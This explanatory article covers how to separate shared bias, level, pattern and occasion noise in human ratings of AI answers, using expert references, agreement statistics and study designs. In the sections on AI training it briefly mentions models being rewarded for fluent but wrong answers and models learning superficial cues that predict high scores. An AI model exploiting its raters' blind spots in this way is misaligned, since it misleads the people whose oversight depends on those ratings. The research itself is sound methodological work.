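# Estimating the bias of human raters against expert judgement when raters are few

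## What are bias and noise in human ratings?

Human ratings are the scores and verdicts that people give to things that are hard to measure directly, such as school essays, grant applications and, increasingly, the answers of AI systems. AI developers use these ratings to train and compare models. The ratings contain two kinds of error. Bias shifts them in one direction, for example when raters are too generous overall. Noise scatters them, so that they are too high for one answer and too low for the next. Averaging more ratings reduces noise but not bias.

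A *rater* is a person whose ratings are being tested, and an *item* is one thing to rate, usually a single AI answer or a pair of answers. The *expert reference* is the score or verdict that an expert gives the item. Experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another, but for now we treat their score as correct. The *signed error* is the rater's score minus the expert reference. If a rater gives 7 to an answer that the expert scores 5, the signed error is +2. A positive error means the rater scored the item higher than the expert did.

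*Shared bias* is the average signed error across the whole population of raters from which the pool is drawn, including people who could have rated but didn't. *Individual leniency* is a rater's own average signed error minus the shared bias, and *severity* is the same quantity with the sign reversed. *Noise* is variation with no constant direction across raters, items and occasions.

In an invented example, four raters, A to D, and an expert score the same 50 AI answers from 0 to 10. The raters' mean signed errors are +1.4 for A, +0.2 for B, +0.9 for C and +0.7 for D. Their average, +0.8, estimates the shared bias, though an estimate from only four raters is imprecise. For each rater, the errors of single ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so they typically differ from the rater's mean error by about two points.

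### How the error splits

The usual measure of overall error is the mean squared error: square every signed error and take the average. Squaring stops errors of +2 and −2 from cancelling, and it has a convenient algebraic property. Write b for the shared bias and d for the distance between one signed error and b. The signed error is then b + d, and its square is

(b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d²

Now average over many ratings. The first term is the same every time, so it stays b². The distances d average to zero, because b is the mean of the errors, and so the middle term drops out. The third term becomes the average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance. Hence

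mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls this equation both "completely trivial" and "extremely important". It is important because bias and noise count equally. Slides from the National Academies compare two groups of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, the other with no bias and a noise of 3.16. Both have a mean squared error of about 10.

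For the four raters, bias² is 0.8² = 0.64. The noise variance is 4.185, of which 4 (2²) comes from the scatter around each rater's own mean and 0.185 from the differences between the four means. The total is 4.825, and bias makes up 13% of it. Kahneman told Nesterak he suspects that noise is a significantly worse source of error than bias in many situations, as it would be here for individual ratings.

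It stops being true once several people rate each answer and someone averages their scores. The bias sits in every score, so it also sits in the average. The deviations d partly cancel, and if they are independent of one another, the average of k of them has only 1/k of the variance:

mean squared error of an average of k raters = bias² + noise variance / k

If a large population of raters had exactly the figures of the four, the error would fall like this:

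| Raters per answer | Bias² | Noise variance / k | Mean squared error | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 4.19 | 4.83 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.69 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 94% |

With seven or more raters per answer, bias is the larger part of the error. A hundred raters per answer would reduce the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 2.2 points to 0.83, but no number of raters would bring it below 0.8. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction for AI debate. A procedure that consults humans can overcome the noise in their answers by taking enough samples, but it needs different questions where they are systematically wrong.

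Dividing the variance by k assumes that the raters' deviations are independent. If the raters confer, or all fall for the same misleading answer, their deviations are correlated, and averaging over more raters doesn't remove the part they share.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The book *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides noise into three kinds. Researchers in fields as different as grant review and radiation oncology have since adopted this division.

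*Level noise* is the spread between raters' averages, with some people consistently generous and others consistently harsh. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, cites a study of asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Because the cases went to judges at random, differences between the cases can hardly explain a gap of that size.

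*Pattern noise* is variation in ratings that depends on the particular combination of rater and item. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, give the example of a grant reviewer who is consistently harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals and another who is consistently harsher on qualitative ones. The two could have identical averages and still disagree on nearly every application. With AI answers, one rater might be lenient on long answers and another on answers that contain code.

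*Occasion noise* is the variation in one person's scores for the same item from day to day. Kahneman et al. cite software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out how the kinds add up. They treat occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, so that

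total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

where each noise is a standard deviation. For the four raters, level noise is 0.43 (the square root of 0.185) and pattern noise is 2, provided that the raters share no errors on particular answers. The squares add up to 4.185; the standard deviations themselves do not add. The figure of 2 mixes lasting quirks with passing moods, and one rating per rater and answer gives no way to separate them. For that, the same rater has to score the same answer twice.

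Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating at work reflects actual performance and the rest is noise. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had several people label the questions of two commonsense tests, one in a laboratory and the other on a crowdsourcing platform, for *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. They computed level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' mean labels and found a non-trivial amount in both settings. Noise in the labels shifted ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 percent and, in some cases, humans' measured performance by almost 10 percent.

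In 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and his co-authors found that stable reviewer tendencies accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement. They measured disagreement as the absolute distance between a reviewer's score and the mean score for the application. A reviewer who always scores one point above that mean and one who always scores one point below it have the same absolute distance, so the two-point gap between them adds nothing to the 3.1%. The figure therefore reflects whether some reviewers habitually stray further from the mean than others, not how much reviewers differ in leniency, and it does not show that level noise is negligible.

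### One rater's bias is the pool's noise

Rater A's generosity is a bias in A's own ratings, because it shifts them in the same direction on every answer and every day. When we consider the ratings of a whole group, the spread of these individual biases across raters counts as noise, called level noise.

If a laboratory employs only A, its ratings have a bias of +1.4. Having A score another 5,000 answers would measure that bias very precisely but would not remove it. If the laboratory instead sends each answer to one of the four raters at random, its ratings have a bias of +0.8. A's extra 0.6 then becomes part of the noise, because the next answer may go to B, whose bias is 0.6 below the four raters' average.

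| Rater | Mean signed error | Its square | Leniency relative to the pool | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 | 1.96 | +0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | +0.2 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | +0.9 | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | +0.7 | 0.49 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | +0.8 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.185 |

The average of the raters' own squared biases, 0.825, equals the squared bias of the pool, 0.64, plus the level noise variance, 0.185. Nothing has gone missing between the two accounts. (The 0.185 describes these four people. An estimate for the population behind them would divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives 0.25.)

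The everyday term "cognitive biases" blurs the same distinction. Kahneman himself uses "bias" to mean both an average error and a psychological mechanism that produces errors. Wahid and his co-authors point out that such a mechanism can contribute to either term of the equation. Sensitivity to a confident tone, for example, produces shared bias if nearly all raters overrate confident prose, but noise if some overrate it and others distrust it.

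Kahneman told Nesterak that bias can be recognised in a single decision, while noise never can. This is true when "bias" means a mechanism with a visible cause, such as rejecting a job candidate because she is a woman. When it means an average error, a single rating is not enough to identify it. A signed error of +3 could come from generosity across the whole population of raters, one rater's generosity, that rater's particular reaction to that kind of answer, or a passing good mood.

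### Why agreement cannot rule out shared bias

Expert references are expensive, but noise can be measured without them by comparing raters with one another. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which interchangeable employees judge the same realistic cases and the organisation examines how much their judgements vary. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent.

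Bias, unlike noise, can't be measured without knowing the correct rating. The excerpt from *Noise* illustrates this with several teams shooting at targets. Someone looking at the back of the targets can still see how spread out the holes are, but can't tell whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye or well to the side.

All four raters scored the same 50 answers, so the expert's scores cancel out when comparing any two raters' biases. A's mean score is 1.2 points above B's regardless of the expert's scores. If the expert had scored every answer 0.8 points higher, the differences between raters would be the same, but the shared bias would be zero.

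With verdicts in place of scores, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula as

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

where Ao is the observed share of items on which two raters agree and Ae is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. In their worked example two people agree on 70 of 100 items, chance alone would produce 54, and kappa is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

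Suppose raters judge 100 AI answers, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad. All raters accept the 40 good answers and reject 30 of the bad ones. They also all accept the other 30 bad answers, perhaps because these are fluent and their mistakes are hard to spot. Any two raters agree on every answer, so Ao is 1. Each rater accepts 70% of the answers and rejects 30%, so Ae is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (1 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 1, the highest possible value, even though 30% of the verdicts are wrong.

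Agreement falls to 0.70 when any of these raters is compared with the expert. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, so kappa is 0.44. The raters' agreement with one another could not have revealed this discrepancy. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Low agreement proves that some ratings are wrong, since two people who contradict each other cannot both be right, but high agreement is compatible with almost any amount of shared error.

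A majority vote would not help either, however many people took part. The errors are also concentrated in one group of answers, which an average signed error can hide. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the shared bias averages +0.30, but it is +1 on the 30 fluent bad answers and 0 on the other 70.

### Human judgements in AI training

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter every stage of developers' efforts to make AI systems behave as people want, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. They list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks.

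AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* makes this question specific in a problem statement on "systematic human error". A model produces text, code or actions, and one or more human raters, possibly helped by weaker AI systems, express preferences that serve as the training signal. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the model has more expertise on the task than the raters do. Ratings can have a signed error only if the first assumption holds. The second makes the 30 fluent bad answers a realistic worry, for instance when a rater cannot tell from reading code whether it will run.

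A uniform bias may do little harm. If a rater adds 0.8 to every score, the addition cancels when training depends only on which of two answers scores higher, though not when a developer reports the average score or sets a pass mark. Bias that affects only some answers is more dangerous, because a model that learns from the verdicts in the kappa example is rewarded for fluent but wrong answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about the same problem in AI safety research, where some tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed, so errors go undetected. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people check the work of models more capable than themselves.

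AISI's list of causes includes idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. Priors that differ from person to person mostly produce level and pattern noise in a pool of raters, while a blind spot that nearly everyone has is a shared bias. AISI asks whether pooling several raters' responses, weighted by their confidence, would improve the training signal. Pooling should help with idiosyncratic priors, but it can help with a shared blind spot only if the raters who fall for the bad answer are also less confident than the others. Testing that requires answers of known quality.

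## Can expert judgement serve as the standard?

So far the expert's score has counted as correct. In fact it is another person's judgement, usually a better informed one, and a signed error measured against it mixes two people's errors:

rater − expert = (rater − truth) − (expert − truth)

The measured bias, averaged over many answers, is the raters' bias minus the expert's bias, so it equals the raters' true bias only if the expert is right on average. Over 50 answers, the expert's random mistakes have little effect, but a consistent error in one direction shifts the estimate. If the expert in the running example scores every answer half a point too low, the four raters' true bias is +0.3, not the measured +0.8. If the expert scores every answer half a point too high, it is +1.3.

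With one expert, the data cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a second expert scores the same 50 answers and her mean is 0.6 points higher. Measured against her scores, the shared bias is only +0.2. The two experts differ in leniency, and scoring more answers would not show which of them is closer to the truth. The number of experts therefore limits how precise a bias estimate can be, however many answers they score.

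### Five ways to build a reference

| Expert reference | Error it removes | Error it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Mistakes that come from lacking the expert's knowledge | The expert's own leniency, quirks and slips |
| Mean of independent experts | Much of each expert's leniency and noise | Errors that the experts share; averages that no expert would have given |
| Discussion to consensus | Slips, overlooked evidence, different readings of the instructions | Deference to the most senior or most confident person |
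| Adjudication of disputed items only | Errors on which the experts disagree | Errors on which they agree; the adjudicator's leniency; anchoring on earlier labels |
| An answer that can be checked | Opinion about whatever the check covers | A mismatch between what the check covers and what the raters judged |

Averaging experts' scores reduces noise, as it does with raters' scores, but only if the experts score independently. Once they have talked, four experts' scores may contain little more information than one expert's, so a panel that wants to discuss should have each expert record a score first.

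Discussion between experts can also change the standard. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied AI agents that handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. Im and a product manager from the same organisation independently labelled 120 of these conversations. They agreed in 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied with company policy. They then met and decided that an agent complied if the final outcome did, even if it had corrected missteps along the way. When they labelled compliance again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.306, because both now answered "compliant" more often and so agreed more often by chance. A rater who had always counted corrected missteps as violations would be too harsh under the new criteria, even though the rater's labels had not changed.

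The two annotators next met to resolve the 62 conversations on which they still disagreed about at least one of three questions. The other 58 kept their labels, so this procedure could correct errors only in conversations where the annotators disagreed. If two experts each get 20% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong, independently of each other, they disagree on 32% of items and are both wrong on 4%. An adjudicator who settles every dispute correctly then cuts the error rate from 20% to 4%. But if both experts are wrong about the same 20%, they have no disputes to settle, and the error rate stays at 20%.

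*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version at Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluators from expert labels. A senior expert decides disputed items, and the company revises its criteria when disputes persist. When experts disagree for deeper reasons, a larger group considers the item and takes a majority vote if it can't agree either.

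An adjudicator who sees the earlier labels may anchor on them, starting from those labels and adjusting too little. This distorts the results most when the labels come from the raters under test. Suppose an expert who sees a rater's score moves a quarter of the way towards it. Every signed error then shrinks by a quarter, so the measured bias falls from +0.8 to +0.6, and the raters also look less noisy. A related mistake is to have experts recheck only the verdicts that a rater disagrees with. Each verdict they change then moves towards the rater's, and nobody rechecks the errors that rater and expert share. Im hid all automated verdicts from the annotators and preserved their labels from before the adjudication, so other researchers can see what the adjudication meetings changed.

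A checkable answer removes the need for opinion, but only on the question it checks. In Im's study, the benchmark compares the final state of the company's database with a stored correct state. If an agent cancels a booking that it should have kept under the policy, the two states will differ, however polite the conversation was. This check matched the adjudicated human labels in an estimated 82% of conversations on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with policy. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 69%. Similarly, a study that compares ratings of *helpfulness* with a check of *correctness* will count some of the difference between the two qualities as rater bias. Researchers can also create checkable items by planting errors in good answers, which the next section discusses.

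### How well do experts agree?

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, worked with recorded role-plays from one German university. Experts scored the students' overall performance, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. In the collection called TICKS, medical students talk to a patient worried about a tick bite; in VACC, they advise a parent who hesitates about vaccinating a baby; in TEACH, trainee teachers hold conversations with parents. The reference for most sessions is one expert's score, but in VACC and TEACH several experts also scored some of the same sessions:

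| | VACC | TEACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the comparison | 6 | 24 |
| Pairs of scores that are identical | 42% | 47% |
| Pairs of scores at most one point apart | 94% | 97% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, but it also works with more than two judges and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Its formula is

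alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The last two rows of the table can both be right. Two experts who scored every session 3 or 4 by each tossing a coin would never differ by more than one point, and half their scores would be identical. But their alpha would be 0, because they would disagree exactly as much as chance predicts. Agreement within one point is a weak test whenever most scores are two neighbouring values, and in these collections most scores are 3 or 4.

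The low alpha in VACC is partly due to the sessions, because six sessions of similar quality leave little variation to agree about, as Hallmen and André point out. An earlier study of the same collection reported much higher agreement on sessions scored by two experts. Its intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than from differences between experts or noise, was between 0.77 and 0.85. In TICKS, where a second expert rated 15% of the sessions, it was 0.80. The VACC experts had also worked together for a long time and had partly agreed on how to rate, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

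In TEACH, the intraclass correlation was 0.53 for a single expert and 0.82 for the mean of four. The second figure follows from the first. If the variance of single scores is set to 1, 0.53 comes from differences between sessions and 0.47 from the experts. Averaging four experts with independent errors leaves the 0.53 unchanged and divides the 0.47 by four, which gives about 0.12. The sessions' share is then 0.53/(0.53 + 0.12), or 0.82. But the 0.53 includes any differences the experts agree on, whether or not they are right. If all four overrate students who speak fluently, that error counts as a difference between sessions and makes the panel look more reliable.

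Neither coefficient shows how far apart the experts' average scores are, which matters most for measuring bias. An intraclass correlation of 0.53 could come from experts who have equal averages but disagree widely on individual answers, and over 50 answers those disagreements would hardly affect the estimate of the shared bias. It could also come from experts who differ by a whole point in leniency, in which case the estimate depends heavily on who sat on the panel. A study that uses several experts should therefore report each one's mean score.

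Experts can disagree even after training. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed 63 experts' ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. The experts had passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks. Across 13 criteria, the correlation between one expert's ratings and another's ranged from 0.19 to 0.47. On the four criteria he examined most closely, Hardy estimated that lasting differences between teachers accounted for 9% to 15% of the variance in ratings. The remaining variance includes real day-to-day changes in a teacher's lessons as well as expert error.

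On every criterion, language models that Hardy trained on these ratings agreed better with a randomly chosen expert than the experts agreed with each other. Yet the models' ratings of the quality of teachers' explanations showed no stable differences between teachers. Hardy suspects that the models had learned which ways of speaking go with high scores. A rater can also exceed the experts' agreement with each other by using superficial features of an answer to predict what an average expert would say.

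Experts can agree more closely when they work from detailed written criteria. Goldfarb and colleagues report alphas of 0.83 and 0.69 for two experts' judgements of the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news, and 0.72 for judgements of political neutrality. The company had refined its criteria until different experts could apply them consistently. Such refinement reduces noise, but it also builds the opinions of whoever wrote the criteria into the reference.

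### When experts and raters share an error

In the earlier example with 40 good and 60 bad answers, all raters accepted 30 fluent bad answers, and their shared bias was +0.30. That figure assumes the expert rejected all 30. If the expert wrongly accepts 10 of them, the expert accepts 50 answers and the raters 70, so the measured bias drops to +0.20. If the expert wrongly accepts all 30, the measured bias is zero and kappa between raters and expert is 1. Subtraction removes any error that experts and raters share, which makes the measured bias too small. Errors in opposite directions make it too large.

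Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they evaluate a diagnostic test and have no perfect test to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can reveal each other's error rates. Theirs is a latent class method: it treats each patient as belonging to an unobserved class, ill or healthy, and infers the classes from the pattern of results. Here the two "tests" are a rater and an expert, and the classes are good and bad answers. The method needs two sets of answers with different shares of good ones, perhaps from a stronger and a weaker AI model:

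| | Both accept | Only the rater accepts | Only the expert accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's answers | 69% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Weaker model's answers | 36% | 20% | 6% | 38% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so it contains three independent numbers, and the table contains six. There are also six unknowns: the share of good answers in each set, the rater's acceptance rates for good and for bad answers, and the same two rates for the expert. Solving the equations gives 80% good answers in one set and 40% in the other. The rater accepts 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, while the expert accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

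Of the stronger model's answers, 80% are good, and the rater accepts 82%, so the rater's true bias is +0.02. Comparing the rater directly with the expert, who accepts 74%, would have given a bias of +0.08, mostly because the expert is too severe.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Both people must have the same error rates in both sets, which fails if the weaker model's mistakes are easier to spot. Both must do better than chance, because otherwise a solution with good and bad exchanged fits equally well. The most important assumption is that their errors are independent within the good answers and within the bad ones. Fluent bad answers violate this assumption because both people mistake them for good ones. If rater and expert both accept all 30, they agree on everything, and the method estimates that neither makes any errors.

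More judges do not necessarily help. With three judges, a single set of answers is enough to estimate their error rates, because the verdicts yield seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. But suppose a study combines four raters, who all accept the 30 fluent bad answers, with one expert who rejects them. The method fits the classes that best explain the verdicts, so the four agreeing raters outweigh the expert. It would estimate that 70 answers are good and that the expert wrongly rejects 30 of them.

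Hardy used a related model for scores on a scale. It assumes that each lesson has an unobserved true score, and that each rater's scores centre on that true score plus a personal bias. Like a direct comparison of raters, such a model can separate the lenient from the severe without a reference, but it has trouble detecting bias that all raters share. If every true score were half a point higher and every rater's bias half a point lower, the predicted ratings would stay the same except near the ends of the scale. Fixing the overall level of the true scores therefore requires outside information, whether a checkable answer or an assumption about the experts. Latent class methods are thus useful for correcting *independent* expert errors, but they offer poor protection against bias that experts and raters share.

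### Answers with more than one defensible rating

All the methods so far assume that each answer has one correct rating. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why it may not. The instruction can leave out context, so that nobody can tell what the user wanted, or the quality being rated can be vague, as "stereotype" is. More expertise doesn't solve either problem.

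*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one rating is reasonable but people must choose one. The paper is about AI systems that replace human raters, but the same thing could happen with lay raters and experts. Suppose 40 of 100 answers could reasonably pass or fail, and raters and experts agree on which 40. Forced to choose, the raters give the benefit of the doubt and pass 30 of them, while the experts pass 10. The two groups agree on the other 60 answers. The measured bias is +0.20, although both groups hold the same view of every answer and differ only in how they choose when either rating is reasonable.

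Asking people to mark *every* rating they consider reasonable would reveal that the two groups agree, which forced choices alone cannot do. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked ratings a response set. They prove that, even if people never pick an option by mistake, their response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the options already distinguish every possible set. A yes-or-no question would therefore need a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

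The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The experiments compared people with AI systems, so the size of the effect between experts and lay raters remains unknown. A difference in how raters break ties can still matter to a developer, because a model trained on their verdicts learns their habit. The remedy is to give clearer instructions about doubtful cases rather than to use better-informed raters.

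Expert judgement can serve as a standard for measuring bias even when experts disagree, because raters' scores over many answers can still be systematically higher than the experts' scores. This doesn't hold for a single answer. If qualified experts give the same answer a 4 and an 8, calling a rater's 7 an error of +1 because the experts average 6 would be false precision. Guerdan and colleagues define bias in a way that doesn't require agreement within the reference group, which may be ordinary users or specialists such as radiologists. They compare the share of items that the tested judge places in a category with the share that the group as a whole places there.

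Scores can be compared in a similar way. If four experts give an answer 4, 5, 6 and 9, a rater's 7 is higher than three of their scores and lower than one. The share of experts below the rater minus the share above is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. This difference would average zero over many answers for raters who scored as the experts do. Consistently positive values mean that the raters are more generous than the experts, even though no answer has a single correct score.

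A comparison of raters with experts should use the full distribution of each group's judgements rather than majority verdicts, which can exaggerate the difference. Suppose 55% of experts and 45% of raters would reject each of 100 answers. The groups differ by 10 percentage points, but their majorities disagree on every answer. Estimating a distribution also takes several expert ratings per item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one person's rating contradicted the whole population's decision on 30% of items.

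The sceptic's objection still holds where experts disagree because they want different things. Half the panel might value caution in medical answers and score one at 8, while the other half values directness and scores it at 2. A rater who gives it 5 then has no error relative to the mean but agrees with no expert. The distribution of expert scores shows both camps, whereas a majority vote hides the smaller one. But we can't tell from the distribution how many experts from each camp belong on the panel, and adding two more cautious experts would change the raters' measured bias even if no rater changed a score.

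## Which study designs separate bias from noise?

Even when everyone accepts the expert reference, a signed error can have several causes at once, and the design of a study determines which of them researchers can separate. For rater r, item i and occasion t, the signed error is a sum of five parts:

eᵣᵢₜ = b + ℓᵣ + cᵢ + pᵣᵢ + oᵣᵢₜ

Suppose rater A gives one of the 50 answers a 9 and the expert gives it a 5. The error of +4 could break down like this:

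| Part | Symbol | Cause in this example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | b | Raters in general are too generous | +0.8 |
| Individual leniency | ℓᵣ | A is more generous than most raters | +0.6 |
| Item error common to all raters | cᵢ | The answer cites a plausible source that doesn't exist, and nearly everyone falls for it | +1.5 |
| Rater-by-item error | pᵣᵢ | A likes answers that contain code, and this one does | +0.6 |
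| Occasion noise | oᵣᵢₜ | A is in a good mood | +0.5 |

Pattern noise combines rater-by-item error and occasion noise. All the parts except b average to zero, because b includes any average they have. In the earlier example, the raters' only mistake was to accept the 30 answers out of 100 that were fluent but bad, and the shared bias was +0.30. The item error common to all raters is then +0.70 on each fluent bad answer (0.30 + 0.70 = 1) and −0.30 on each of the others (0.30 − 0.30 = 0). The shared bias therefore depends on the mix of answers. If 60 of the 100 answers were fluent but bad, the same raters making the same mistake would have a shared bias of +0.60.

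### From one rating per item to two experts

The design that needs the fewest scores gives each answer to one rater and uses no expert. Each score then combines the answer's quality with all five parts of the error. If the laboratory assigns the answers at random, every rater gets answers of about the same average quality, so differences between the raters' mean scores partly reflect leniency. With only 50 answers, though, these differences are weak evidence, because each of the four raters scores just 12 or 13. If the answers' quality has a standard deviation of 2, like the errors, the means of two equally lenient raters typically differ by about 1.1 points through chance. A and B, the most and least generous of the four, differ by 1.2. Adding an expert score for each answer removes the answer's quality from the comparison and gives an estimate of the shared bias, but the last three parts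 of the equation still can't be separated.

In a crossed design, all four raters score all 50 answers. This takes four times as many ratings, but quality cancels when two raters' scores for the same answer are compared, and the chance difference between their means falls to about 0.4. Suppose one rater gives two answers an 8 and a 6, and another gives them a 7 and a 3. The first rater is 1 point higher on one answer and 3 points higher on the other. The average difference, 2 points, estimates the difference in leniency. The two differences each deviate from that average by one point because of rater-by-item error and occasion noise. The design can't separate shared bias or common item error from quality.

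Using the raters' own average as the reference doesn't solve this. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated all 12 videos on ten criteria. (The paper calls them experts, but they count as raters here because their ratings were being tested.) One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The average of the 12 scores contains this mistake in full, so the raters' average error relative to that average is zero.

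A crossed design with one expert label per item gives estimates of the shared bias and of each rater's leniency, both relative to that expert. But the expert's mistakes can look like errors that the raters share. Suppose an answer deserves a 7 and the expert gives it a 5. The raters give it 7, 7, 8 and 6, so their signed errors are +2, +2, +3 and +1. All four seem to have overrated the answer, but their average error of +2 comes entirely from the expert's mistake. If xᵢ is the expert's error on item i, each rater's signed error contains cᵢ − xᵢ, which is the same for every rater.

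The covariance of two raters' signed errors measures how far they rise and fall together from answer to answer. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', then

covariance = variance of c + variance of x

In the running example, each rater's errors have a variance of 4 around that rater's mean. If the covariance between any two raters is 1, then 3 of the 4 is rater-by-item error and occasion noise. The remaining 1 could be common item error, expert noise or any mixture of the two, and adding raters would not reveal the split. The expert's noise matters little for an average over 50 answers. It matters more when a laboratory picks out the ten answers with the highest average signed errors to see what fools its raters, because it will also pick answers that the expert scored too harshly. Dong and colleagues found 16 cases in which their reference differed from the raters' mean by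 at least 0.8 points in the direction of the AI system's judgement. They treat 16 as an upper limit on the number of problems that only the AI system spotted, since some cases may just be disagreements. For the meiosis video, the disagreement can be settled with a textbook.

Repeated ratings separate rater-by-item error from occasion noise. When A scores the same answer twice, everything except occasion noise stays the same, including the expert label. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one. So if the differences between first and second scores have a variance of 2, occasion noise has a variance of 1, and rater-by-item error accounts for the other 2 of the 3. Averaging several of A's scores for one answer reduces the occasion noise, but averaging out A's fondness for code requires other raters. The two sittings should be on different days, because a good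 mood that lasts all afternoon raises every score A gives in that time. This looks like leniency, and scoring more answers in the same sitting won't average it out.

A second expert makes it possible to separate common item error from expert noise, but only if the two experts' mistakes are independent. When A is measured against one expert and B against the other, their signed errors no longer share an expert label, so the covariance contains only the variance of c, the common item error. If the covariance drops from 1 to 0.4, the common item error has a variance of 0.4 and the first expert's noise accounts for the other 0.6. The raters were therefore less noisy than they seemed, with a variance of 3.4 around their own means instead of 4.

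Some questions don't need a second expert. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise on how to check automated tools that search the records of AI systems. For objective questions, such as whether a tool call succeeded, they recommend direct measurement or one careful person, with others only to catch lapses of attention. They recommend several people for judging harmfulness, quality or tone.

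| Design | What it can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per item, no expert | Differences in leniency, roughly, if answers go to raters at random | Shared bias, answer quality and all other error |
| Crossed raters, no expert | Differences in leniency; scatter within raters | Shared bias and common item error with answer quality; rater-by-item error with occasion noise |
| Crossed raters, one expert label per item | Shared bias relative to the expert; individual leniency | Common item error with expert noise; rater-by-item error with occasion noise |
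| Crossed raters, one expert label, repeated ratings | Also rater-by-item error from occasion noise | Common item error with expert noise |
| Crossed raters, two independent experts, repeated ratings | Also common item error from expert noise | The raters' errors with any errors the experts share |

### When raters score different items

Crossed designs are expensive, so many studies give different items to different raters. Suppose A and B score answers 1 to 25, C and D score answers 26 to 50, and there is no expert. Scores from A and B average 7, and scores from C and D average 6. A and B may be one point more lenient, the answers they scored may be one point better, or each may explain part of the gap. If we add any amount to the leniency of A and B and subtract it from the quality of their 25 answers, every predicted score stays the same. Having all four raters score the same answers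 ten more times would not separate leniency from quality.

A linked design solves this problem by connecting raters through shared answers. Suppose C also scores some of the first 25 answers. If A averages 7.5 on these and C averages 7.0, A is 0.5 points more lenient than C. D has no answers in common with A, but if C is 0.2 points more lenient than D on the second set, A must be 0.7 points more lenient than D.

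A link between two raters is weak if they share only a few answers. With the noise of the running example, five shared answers would leave a typical chance error of 1.1 points in the comparison of A with C, twice the difference being measured. That error also carries over to the comparison of A with D. The shared answers should also resemble the rest. If they all contain code, they show only how A and C differ on answers with code.

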